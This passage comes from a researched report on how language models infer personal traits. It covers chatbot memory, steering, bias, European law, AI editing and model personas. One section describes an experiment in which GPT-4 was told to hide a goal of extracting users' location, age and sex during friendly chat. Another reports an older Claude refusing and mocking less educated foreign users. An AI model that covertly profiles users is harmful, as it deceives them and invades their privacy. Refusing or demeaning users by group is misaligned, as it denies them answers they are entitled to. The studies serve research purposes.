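Learning Oates's age in this way, rather than inferring it from her prose, requires the model to have encountered her work before. Its success is therefore no evidence that it could guess the age of an unknown writer with a similar style. For an unknown writer, the model can use only the explicit statements, topics and habits of style examined in the earlier sections.

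Inferring an author's traits can help name them by narrowing the search. Fable attributed a review in *Nature Sustainability* to the economist Caspar Kaiser partly because the reviewer claimed to be a wellbeing researcher and combined British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. Those clues identified one person only because few specialists hold the review's view of economic growth and happiness, and Fable had learned who they are. The same spelling and syntax in a stranger's hotel complaint would suggest, at most, where the writer lives and what their first language is.

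Recognition can also inflate a test of trait inference. If a model recognises a share k of the writers and knows the trait for all of them, and is right about a share a of the rest from the text alone, its overall accuracy is

k + (1 − k)a

A model that names 55% of the writers, as Fable did on the ICML reviews, and gets the trait right for all of them would score 82% overall even if it inferred the trait correctly for only 60% of the rest. Staab and colleagues' check for memorised comments would not show whether a model had identified the writer. This probably mattered little for the models of 2023, but a similar test of a model like Fable would need to score the writers it can name separately from those it can't.

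## Chatbots that keep profiles of their users

A company that runs a chatbot gets its users' writing directly, because they type it into the company's product, usually while logged in to an account. Some chatbots also save notes about each user and use them in later conversations, a feature called memory. ChatGPT writes nearly all of its notes without a request from the user. Most repeat or summarise what the user typed, and the inferences researchers have described are mainly small ones about tastes and plans.

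### What ChatGPT had saved

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT archives of 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people demand a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. The participants did so and donated their copies. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories about 65 of them.

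The archives record each use of the internal tool that saves a memory, so the researchers could trace every memory to the message that triggered it. They searched those messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "store", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases, so ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories unprompted. That figure may be slightly too high, because the paper lists only English search terms and 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages. But Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found signs of a request for only 0.6% of 12,112 memories from 766 users in India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere.

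Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the memories using the GDPR's definitions of personal data and of especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. It labelled 28% of the memories as personal data and 7% as sensitive. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 memories by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. Answering "no" to every question would have matched GPT-4o more often, about 82% of the time averaged over the two categories, if the 100 memories were typical. The 28% and 7% are therefore rough estimates.

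GPT-4o also labeled 52% of the memories as psychological, and here the researchers' labels matched 93% of the time. The categories came from research on "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and feel, and they broadly cover emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and the understanding of non-literal language. Of the psychological memories, 73% recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal. A memory in the "knowledge" category recorded that a user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was. The 52% therefore doesn't mean that half the memories were judgments of personality, although a note that someone fears failure when making career decisions comes close to describing neuroticism.

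In Garimella's larger sample, which GPT-5 labelled, about 65% of memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. More sensitive memories included a student's database password and lists of psychiatric drugs with doses. Another 5.8% identified somebody other than the user, such as a child or a former partner, who had no way of knowing the memory existed.

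Memories that are harmless individually can also identify someone when combined. For example, a city, a job title, an employer and a spouse's first name may together fit only one person. GPT-5 rated the risk of identification as medium for 83% of the 577 users with at least three memories, and as high for 2.3%. These ratings are a model's estimates, not the results of attempts to identify anyone, and Garimella describes the analysis as a first pass that may contain errors.

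### How many memories were inferences

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each memory with the user's messages and earlier memories, and rate how well they supported it.

| Rating | Share of memories | What the user wrote | What ChatGPT saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | Asked for help preparing questions for a job interview | Is preparing for a job interview |
| Logically inferred | 14% | Asked for cheap meals that give more energy | Wants more energy through a change of diet |
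| Weakly supported | 5% | Asked for bands like Nirvana | Likes Nirvana |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | Asked for a cover letter and uploaded a file | The user's name |

Roughly one memory in seven was a reasonable inference, and one in eleven had little or no support. Two researchers checked 50 of GPT-4o's ratings and agreed with them about 94% of the time. Some of the "unsupported" memories may be correct, since GPT-4o couldn't see uploaded files. The name in the last example probably came from such a file.

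The paper's best-known figure for accuracy, 84%, is actually the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's messages or in earlier memories. The share is 47% when the memory is compared with only the message that triggered it. Overlapping words are weak evidence that a memory is right. If a user asked for bands like Nirvana, "User hates Nirvana" would score the same as "User likes Nirvana". Because earlier memories count as support, one mistaken memory can also make the next one look well founded.

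The study shows how faithfully ChatGPT recorded what users typed, but nobody asked them whether the memories were true. A memory can match the conversation and still be wrong about the person, for example if they were asking on behalf of a friend or writing lines for a fictional character.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI has since replaced much of the system that Dash and colleagues studied. A modest change came in January 2026, when ChatGPT became better at finding details in paying users' past chats and began to list the chats it had used, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

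The larger change came in June. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that combines information from many conversations and revises it over time. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. An earlier version of this process had supplemented the saved list since April 2025, so ChatGPT may have been able to use more information about these users than the 2,050 saved entries.

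The new system shows users a summary instead of a list. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary can leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". If a user selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the information less often, but the original source of the information remains. A summary built from many chats is also harder to audit than a list, because researchers can't trace each statement to a single message.

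OpenAI also directly infers at least one demographic trait, age. Since January 2026 it has used a model to predict whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the user is active and their patterns of use. If the model mistakes an adult for a teenager, they get the teenage version of ChatGPT but can leave it by verifying their age with a selfie.

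In February, OpenAI began testing advertisements on its free and cheapest plans in the United States. If a user has turned on ad personalisation, ChatGPT can use their past chats and memories to choose the ads. Advertisers receive only aggregate figures, such as how many people saw an ad.

### A chatbot that steers the conversation

ChatGPT's memory feature saves details that happen to come up in conversation. A chatbot could also ask questions designed to draw out personal details, and Staab and colleagues simulated one that did. They told GPT-4 to be an engaging conversational partner while secretly finding out the user's place of residence, age and sex. Before each reply, GPT-4 wrote a hidden summary of what it had learned and how it planned to learn more.

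GPT-4 also played the users. The researchers gave each user an invented profile and examples based on the hardest comments in their Reddit study, and told it not to reveal its personal details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex).

GPT-4 scored 26 to 30 percentage points higher than these figures on each of the three traits when it was tested on real Reddit comments. Staab and colleagues nevertheless describe the two sets of results as similar, and take this as a sign that the simulated users were realistic. The simulated users were told to keep secrets, which could explain the gap, but then the comparison can't show that they behaved like real people.

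The 224 conversations also involved only 20 profiles, so the effective sample is smaller than 224. If the chatbot consistently succeeded with some profiles and failed with others, the margin of error would be about ±20 percentage points.

Simulated users can show that a model is able to pursue a hidden goal while keeping up an ordinary conversation, but not how often it would succeed with real people. When the same model plays both sides, it may write what it considers typical of a 45-year-old from Cape Town and then recognise its own stereotype. Real people could be easier targets, because they don't usually set out to hide their age, or harder ones, because they can lie, lose interest or become suspicious.

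The researchers used simulated users because they thought testing such a chatbot on real people would raise serious ethical concerns. Peters, Cerf and Matz did test a covert assessor on real people. Their study is better evidence that steering works, although it assessed personality instead of demographics.

### How well people anticipate inferences

People can protect themselves from such inferences only if they can tell what their messages reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and colleagues showed each of 240 participants four short comments. Each comment allowed a language model to infer one of eight traits. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each trait, without knowing that only one was correct.

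Participants rated the correct trait as likely or very likely 48% of the time, compared with 40% if they had chosen points on the five-point scale at random. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

A second score gives equal weight to identifying the correct trait and to ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged .58. Wang and colleagues compare this with .40 for random answers, which score low partly because the neutral midpoint always counts as wrong. Participants did only slightly better than the .50 that someone would get by rating all eight traits "very likely", or all eight "very unlikely", without reading the comments.

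After the researchers revealed the trait, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of their four comments, while 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four. ChatGPT's rewrites hid the trait in half of the comments, compared with 28% for the participants' rewrites.

One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz, a former royal palace. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", but a model could still identify the city, presumably because few famous palaces have such a ghost. A participant hid the city by changing the monarch to a man, calling the palace a "local ghost story spot", and leaving out that the halls were ornate. Hiding a trait can therefore require removing several clues, each of which may look harmless alone.

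The comments were synthetic and resembled forum posts more than messages to a chatbot. Participants also knew the study was about privacy, which could have made them more alert than usual, but they had less reason to care about an invented stranger's secrets than about their own.

Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites users' messages before they reach the chatbot. In one of their examples, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. GPT-4o judged at least 94% of 36 rewritten messages to be less closely tied to the user than the originals. But this comparison doesn't show whether a model could still infer personal facts from the rewritten messages. People who ask how to quit cannabis are far more likely to use it than people who don't ask, so the rewritten question is still strong evidence that the user smokes cannabis.

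### Whether a chatbot's answers depend on who is asking

An inferred trait has more serious consequences if it changes the advice a person receives. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested this with 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their gender, ethnicity and age. They added the same set of questions to the end of each conversation, as though the person had asked them next, and compared the answers from two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3.

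The questions were about whether a symptom needed medical attention, whether the user qualified for a government benefit, what their legal rights were, whether a politically charged statement was true, and what starting salary they should expect. The right answer did not depend on the user's identity. A doctor had confirmed this for the medical questions, and the benefit and salary questions included all the relevant facts.

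On some of these subjects, the models' answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men. Chance alone would produce such a difference on about 5% of questions. Llama 3 was more likely to advise Black users than White users to seek medical attention. The models recommended higher salaries for women than for men, and lower salaries for non-White applicants than for White applicants. They were also more likely to give older users answers that fit a conservative view of political facts.

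These differences are widespread but small. In the paper's charts, average salary differences are a few hundred dollars at most. The effects on yes-or-no answers reach about 0.1 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%. Because each question draws on thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. For medicine and law, the researchers also chose questions on which each model was especially uncertain, where a slight influence has the most effect.

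The experiment also can't show that the models inferred anyone's identity. The groups may have talked about different subjects, and a conversation about illness could lead a model to give more cautious advice about the next symptom, whoever the user is. Similarly, programs that seem to detect gender may be detecting topic. Users get unequal advice either way, but removing a model's stereotypes wouldn't help if the subject of the earlier conversation caused the difference.

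One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the topic the same. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models (2026)* uses 50 scenarios, each with several versions of a five-turn conversation that differ only in small cues to race, gender or age, such as a food or a hobby. However, GPT-4o wrote the conversations, so the cues may be more stereotyped than those in real messages.

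The cue used to signal a user's demographic group can change a study's result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, chat histories and explicit labels, and finds that they lead to different conclusions about bias. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), chat histories often lowered the models' scores for White users and raised them for Black users, but stating the user's race reversed this pattern on two of the tests. The paper suggests that models don't connect a user's chat history with the models' internal representation of an explicit label. If so, a model can respond differently to Black and White users without first inferring their race.

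Results for dialect are mixed too. Kearney and colleagues describe one study in which models recommended harsher sentences for defendants who tweeted in African American English than for those who tweeted in standard American English. In another, dialect did not significantly affect recommendations about where to live or study.

A chatbot with memory may turn a weak cue about a user's education or nationality into a saved note that states it outright. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested the effect of such statements by placing a short biography before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, an early Claude Opus and the smallest Llama 3 all answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English.

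Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time. These models are more than two years old, and some of the biographies were caricatures, so the percentages probably don't apply to current chatbots. The experiment still shows that a few sentences about a user, much like those in a memory file, can make a model withhold an answer it would give somebody else.

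### How European law treats inferred traits

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information doesn't have to come from the person or be true. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, about a trainee accountant's exam script, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that opinions and assessments, including an examiner's comments, can be personal data. A chatbot's note that a user seems anxious is therefore personal data.

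By this definition, almost every ChatGPT memory is personal data, even "User likes Nirvana", because OpenAI stores it under an identifiable person's account. The 28% that Dash and colleagues reported is better understood as the share of memories in which GPT-4o identified personal details in the text itself.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. A company can process such data only under specific exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. Age, gender, income, home city and the Big Five personality traits are not on the list.

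In Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court extended this protection to data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations included the name of the person's spouse or partner, which can reveal the person's sexual orientation even though a name isn't sensitive in itself. The Court ruled that publishing information from which readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data.

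Taken literally, this could cover much ordinary writing, because a model can draw some conclusion about religion or politics from almost anything. Two later rulings widened the protection. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In a 2024 case about medicines sold online, it held that an order can count as health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine. But none of these cases concerned writing style. A partner's name makes a deduction about sexual orientation nearly certain, while a habit of style might raise the probability of a trait from 50% to 55%. The Court hasn't decided whether such a weak clue is enough.

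Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the law protects people better against misuse of the data they provide than against what companies infer from it. For example, people have a right to correct inaccurate data, but it is hard to prove that a prediction about their future behaviour is inaccurate. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right covering inferences that are hard to verify, are used in important decisions, and either invade privacy or could damage a reputation.

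Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference. This is still a proposal, but if it became law, an employer would struggle to justify personality scores inferred from an applicant's ordinary chats with an assistant, because Peters and colleagues found that such scores had a correlation of only .12 with people's own answers.

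The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices treat typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the typed text, when they discuss emotion recognition. On that reading, the ban doesn't apply to a chatbot that infers a user's religion from their words, though Article 9 of the GDPR still can. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. One could argue, for example, that writing style is a behavioural characteristic.

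Other parts of the AI Act don't depend on biometrics. Its ban on social scoring covers scores based on "inferred or predicted" personality characteristics when the scores lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Its rules for high-risk systems cover software that evaluates job applicants, including software that analyzes only their writing.

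## How much of a writer shows through AI editing or an assumed persona

When a chatbot polishes someone's writing, it adds words that the writer didn't choose. For most personal traits, programs trained on unedited writing lose roughly a third to a half of their advantage over guessing on the edited text, but most of the facts and feelings in it survive. When language models write as themselves or play a character, they describe themselves consistently and often write in a recognisable style, but their self-descriptions don't reliably predict what they do.

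### More uniform writing

Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven collections for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026). Three of the collections, which contain Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, run from 2018 to after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers gave each text a complexity score, based on features such as vocabulary variety, and tracked how much the scores varied from month to month.

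The variance declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release, although it had already been falling in the abstracts. The share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news. The result for the stories is shaky because the researchers estimated 41 coefficients from only 62 months of data.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that AI editing makes writing more uniform. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using prompts as simple as "Rephrase the following text". They report that variance fell significantly, by 21% to 50%, except when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, which raised it by 23%.

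Editing can make writing more uniform without hiding the writer's traits. If editing moves every text's complexity score 30% closer to the average, the variance falls by about half, but the most complex text is still the most complex, and the correlation between complexity and any trait stays the same. Editing hides a trait only if it also changes where texts fall relative to one another.

### Traits before and after editing

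To test this, Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict traits from people's original texts, then compared their accuracy on other people's originals and on AI-edited versions of the same texts. For personality, they used 2,348 of the stream-of-consciousness essays that other researchers have given to language models. For empathy, they used 57 people's reactions to news articles, and for moral values, the Facebook posts of 2,691 people. These writers had all filled in questionnaires. For gender, age and political party, they used speeches by 710 members of the US Congress.

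The table shows F1 scores. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the programs' advantage over guessing that remained after editing.

| Trait | Random guessing | Original text | AI-edited text | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | .495 | .694 | .623 | 64% |
| Big Five (average) | .514 | .658 | .602 | 61% |
| Political party | .490 | .664 | .591 | 58% |
| Empathy | .541 | .657 | .603 | 53% |
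| Moral values | .521 | .640 | .578 | 48% |
| Age (four groups) | .244 | .351 | .260 | 15% |

According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, the programs were six percentage points less accurate on average after editing. This was a substantial part of their advantage over guessing, which was already small. They lost almost all of that advantage for age. Among the Big Five traits, they kept the most of it for agreeableness (71%) and the least for neuroticism (47%).

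In one exception, programs became better at identifying people who care strongly about preventing harm, with the F1 score rising from .619 to .648. The researchers suggest this may be because companies train models to be helpful and harmless, which could lead the models to keep or strengthen caring language.

When the programs misclassified the writers of edited texts, they tended to label them as older, male and Democratic, and as more open, more agreeable and less extraverted. A shift in one direction can lower a program's score even if editing destroys no information about the writer.

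Suppose a program sorts Democrats from Republicans with an F1 score of .66, and its scores for each party follow a bell curve. If editing shifts every speech's score three-quarters of a standard deviation towards "Democrat", the F1 score falls to .60, even though the speeches stay in the same order. The researchers found a fall from .66 to .59. Someone who knew that a chatbot had edited the speeches could recover most of the loss by adjusting the program's threshold, as Brooke and Hirst did when they applied their native-language classifier to a new kind of text.

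The researchers didn't train any programs on edited writing. Their figures therefore show how much editing lowers the accuracy of a program trained only on unedited text, and probably overstate the protection against one trained on edited text. They also kept only the programs that had done better than chance on the original texts. Some of those had probably done so partly by luck, and their accuracy would have fallen somewhat on a new version of the texts.

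It is also unclear whether editing makes everybody seem older and more Democratic. The speeches date from 1873 to 2017, and a chatbot changes much more when it puts a nineteenth-century speech into modern English than when it edits a modern email. The three editing models are also several generations old.

### The clues that survive

The researchers also checked whether certain kinds of words still correlated with certain traits after editing. The table shows some of these correlations in the student essays, before and after each model rephrased them.

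| Trait and words | Original | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism and negative emotion | .19 | .18 | .21 | .21 |
| Neuroticism and "I" or "me" | .15 | -.02 | .16 | .15 |
| Extraversion and positive emotion | .10 | .09 | .12 | .10 |
| Conscientiousness and anger | -.12 | -.12 | -.11 | -.04 |
| Agreeableness and swearing | -.12 | -.02 | -.06 | -.03 |

Clues from what people write about lost little of their predictive value when a chatbot rephrased the essays. An essay full of worries, for example, still expresses them after rephrasing. Word choice became less informative. The use of long words correlated with openness at .09 in the original essays but only between zero and about .04 after rephrasing, presumably because the model had chosen many of the long words itself.

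The effect also depends on the model and the request. Gemini Pro removed the link between using "I" and neuroticism when it rephrased the essays, but kept it when asked only to improve the syntax and grammar.

Sourati and colleagues count a link as lost when it stops being statistically significant, which makes some losses look larger than they are. For example, they list pronouns as a lost sign of extraversion, but the correlation only fell from .064 to .055. With about 2,300 essays, a difference that small could easily be chance.

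Editing may affect human readers differently. Observers give swearing too much weight when they judge agreeableness, so a chatbot that removes it takes away a valid clue but also the cause of many wrong guesses. This study did not have people judge the edited texts, so it is unknown whether editing would make their judgments more or less accurate.

Facts are the hardest thing for ordinary polishing to hide, because a good editor keeps them. The researchers used an automatic score to compare each text's meaning before and after editing, and 87% of the scores were above .95 out of 1. If someone mentions leaving school the summer before the Berlin Wall came down, the polished version will probably include that detail too. Polishing is therefore a weak defence against language models that infer a writer's age or city from such details. Paraphrasing, similarly, often fails to stop them from identifying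 the author.

A reader can also often tell that a person is behind an edited text. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who came up with a document's ideas and who wrote its prose. When a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or edited the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a person 99% of the time and detected the AI's part in the prose 81% of the time. Some of the edits it missed may have been tiny, since the lightest edits in one collection changed only about 2% of the words.

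### Three kinds of consistency

If a chatbot can blur a person's traits, it is natural to ask whether it puts traits of its own in their place. Researchers speak of a model's "personality" or "persona", and of whether it is consistent, but they measure different things:

- A model has a stable self-description if it gives similar answers about itself every time someone asks.
- It has a stable style if its writing keeps the same recognisable features from one task to another.
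- It has stable behaviour if it makes similar kinds of choices in different situations. For the behaviour to fit a persona, the choices must also go in the direction that the persona implies, so that an agreeable character gives way more often than a disagreeable one.

The same formula can measure all three:

consistency = B / (B + W)

Here B is the variance between different models or personas, and W is the variance within one of them across repeated questions, tasks or situations. The score is near 1 when each persona behaves consistently and differs from the others, and near 0 when knowing the persona hardly helps predict the next answer.

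There is strong evidence that models' self-descriptions are stable. There is also strong evidence that their style is stable, at least for models from the three leading companies. The evidence that their behaviour is stable is mixed, and mostly negative. A model can be stable in any one of these ways without the others, so consistent questionnaire answers are not enough to show that it has a personality. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them.

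### Models describing themselves

Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a study by Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff, published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. They asked 70 people and seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, to fill in personality questionnaires and answer open questions in German about their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress. Each model answered ten times, which produced 70 model texts to compare with the 70 human ones.

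The models' profiles were fairly stable over the repetitions. They described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did.

However, a model's answers can be stable without being distinctive. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a Big Five questionnaire 20 times each. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5's openness averaged 4.69, with a standard deviation of only .17 between repetitions, compared with .66 between people. But the other two models averaged 4.58 and 4.68, so by the formula above, consistency on openness is below .1. All three models reliably score high on openness, so the trait can't be used to tell them apart. On extraversion, where GPT-3.5 stands out, consistency is about .65.

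Training explains some of this steadiness. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After training, the models' Big Five answers varied about 40% less and showed more openness and agreeableness and less neuroticism, which a company would want in an assistant.

Models can also answer consistently with a description that someone else supplies. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questionnaires in the roles of real people with known Big Five profiles. Its answers were more internally consistent than the people's own. That is a reason for some suspicion, since real people who call themselves tidy will often admit to a messy desk, and a short description leaves out such exceptions.

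### Judging the self-descriptions

Ten people and six chatbots read the 140 texts from the Mainz study and rated the writers' traits. Accuracy in the usual sense can be measured only for the texts written by people. Comparing the ratings with a model's questionnaire answers can show whether a judge agrees with the model's self-description, but not whether that description is true.

Mainz University reports that both people and chatbots could infer traits from the texts, but gives no correlations, so the result can't be compared with the .1 to .3 that models usually reach on ordinary posts. The judges' biases are clearer, with chatbots rating the human writers higher on openness and self-esteem than the human judges did. The human judges rated the models higher than the human writers on every trait, especially emotional stability. This matches how the models had described themselves.

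The judges also had to decide whether a person or a model had written each text. Half the texts were by models, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The human judges were right 83% of the time and the chatbots 67%, although the best two chatbots, Gemma and Gemini, did about as well as the average person. The judges mistook models for people more often than the reverse. The human judges said they had looked for long answers and stilted, technical language.

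The chatbots' 67% is out of date as a measure of what models can do. On a test by Desai and colleagues, accuracy at recognising who wrote a text's prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Fable 5.2 in 2026. That test used other kinds of text and included AI-edited documents, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the 67%, but they show a large improvement.

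### Whether behaviour follows the description

A person's agreeableness score on a questionnaire predicts a little about how they will act. Han and colleagues tested whether the same is true of 12 assistant-trained language models. They measured, among other things, how many cards a model turned over in a gambling game and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

About 24% of the possible links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, more than the 5% expected by chance, so the models' answers had some relation to their behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links went in the direction that psychologists find in people, about as often as chance would produce. A model's self-reported agreeableness therefore didn't help predict which way it would act.

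A weakness of this part of the study is that the researchers analysed each model separately. This is a bit like checking whether one person takes more risks on the days when they tick "agree" instead of "strongly agree". Runs of the same model hardly vary in how they describe themselves, so even a real link would be hard to find.

Their experiment with personas is more convincing because it changed the models' self-descriptions a lot. Telling models to be agreeable raised their ratings of their own agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but barely changed their tendency to give in to the user (.03, not statistically significant).

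In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire built around the things models actually do, to address the objection that questionnaires designed for people may not suit models. The models' answers still didn't predict their behaviour.

Other experiments have found that a persona does change behaviour. Hedrih's *How steering an AI’s personality changes the way it interacts with others* (2026) reports that agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation in a study of three models, and that the other traits had limited effects. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* summarises a study of 18 models in which prompts that changed a model's measured personality also changed how it carried out some tasks.

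These findings are compatible if a persona affects behaviour mainly when its description comes close to stating what to do. Telling a model that it is kind and trusting nearly tells it to cooperate in a game, but it is much less clear what such a character should do when a user disagrees about a moral dilemma. If so, a persona may not carry over to situations its description doesn't mention.

Larger models may do better. In Han and colleagues' tests, the links went in the same direction as in humans 68% of the time for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only Qwen3's figure was clearly above chance. Models in late 2026 are much more capable than either.

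### Style across tasks

Style is better evidence that something about a model stays constant. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 AI companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, 25 of each. They then asked five models to name the company whose model wrote each text, without giving them a list of candidates.

| Model doing the naming | Right company: Anthropic, OpenAI or Google texts | Right company: texts from eight others | Exact model, all texts |
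|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Opus and Argon both identified the company behind about 98% of the texts from the three leading companies. All the models wrote from the same prompts, so topic can't explain this. Opus also identified the company behind two models released after Opus itself, so a company's style seems to carry over from one model to the next. This also helps to explain why the exact model was hard to name. Fable named it correctly for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

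The models doing the naming described each company's style in similar terms. They associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with quiet endings and fairness to opposing views, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and clichés. Each company's style includes some habits that appear across genres and others that appear in only one, such as Claude's returning motifs in stories and its closing quotations in news articles.

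Some of the clues are only punctuation, which a user could change in seconds. GPT's texts tend to have curly quotation marks, Gemini's mix curly and straight ones, and Claude's have spaces around dashes.

A style can also pass from one company's models to another's. Fable, Opus and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, although Fable had correctly attributed most texts by Moonshot's previous two releases. Desai and colleagues point to reports that both companies had trained models on Claude's output. They also found some of Claude's particular habits, such as its dry wit, in the new models' texts, so the three models weren't just defaulting to a familiar name.

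### Recovering an assigned persona

None of the models in that test was writing as a character. When a model does, readers can often work out facts about the character. GPT-5, for example, usually identified the sex and age of the invented commenters in SynthPAI. But the comments contain clues such as jobs and places, so GPT-5's accuracy doesn't show that the writing sounds like a person of that age or sex.

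Human readers respond to a persona's manner as well. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, people chatted with versions of GPT-4 that researchers had prompted to sound extraverted or introverted. In a later experiment, they chatted with versions of GPT-4.1 that matched their own Big Five profile or reversed it. According to the paper, people's sense of connection depended on the traits they shared with the model, so the persona almost certainly showed in the writing. But the researchers didn't measure whether people could name the persona, and a reader may warm to a lively chat partner without thinking of it as extraverted. Stereotypes can also mislead readers about a persona, as they did one participant in *A Cracked Mirror*.

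A model's default manner can show through a role. In *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025) asked six models to answer Reddit posts as several different social media users. They then used programs trained to detect personality and gender to score the models' comments and 11,678 comments by real users. The models' comments scored higher on agreeableness and lower on neuroticism than the real users' comments, and varied less in how masculine or feminine they seemed.

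These scores measure only whether the text resembles writing by agreeable people, because an invented user has no true score to compare them with. The prompt also let the models choose the characters. A model told to play a particular irritable person might do it well.

Varadarajan, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistent Lack of Variance of Psychological Factors*, found the same narrow range in essays, reviews and several other kinds of text. They estimated 13 traits for each text, including age, gender and the Big Five. A program then sorted the texts into two groups, without labels showing which were by people, and classed the more varied group as human. This worked well for film reviews (an F1 score of .81) and English essays (.78).

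The program did much worse on the other seven collections. When half the texts are by AI, labeling everything as AI scores .67, and the program beat that on only one of the seven, with .68. On Reddit posts, it labeled every AI text and nearly every human text as AI. Large numbers of AI texts, taken together, show a narrow range of traits, but this is often too weak a clue to identify a single one.

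## Claims that traits cannot be inferred and claims that they should not be

Companies that build chatbots must decide which inferences about people their products should make, and how to explain the ones they refuse. They might refuse because nobody can infer the trait from the material, or because somebody could infer it but shouldn't. Evidence about accuracy can refute the first reason but not the second.

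OpenAI drew on both when it set rules for GPT-4o, a model that can listen to speech as well as read text.

### OpenAI's two categories for voices

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report that accompanied the model, sorts inferences about a speaker by whether the audio could support them.

| | Ungrounded inference | Sensitive trait attribution |
|---|---|---|
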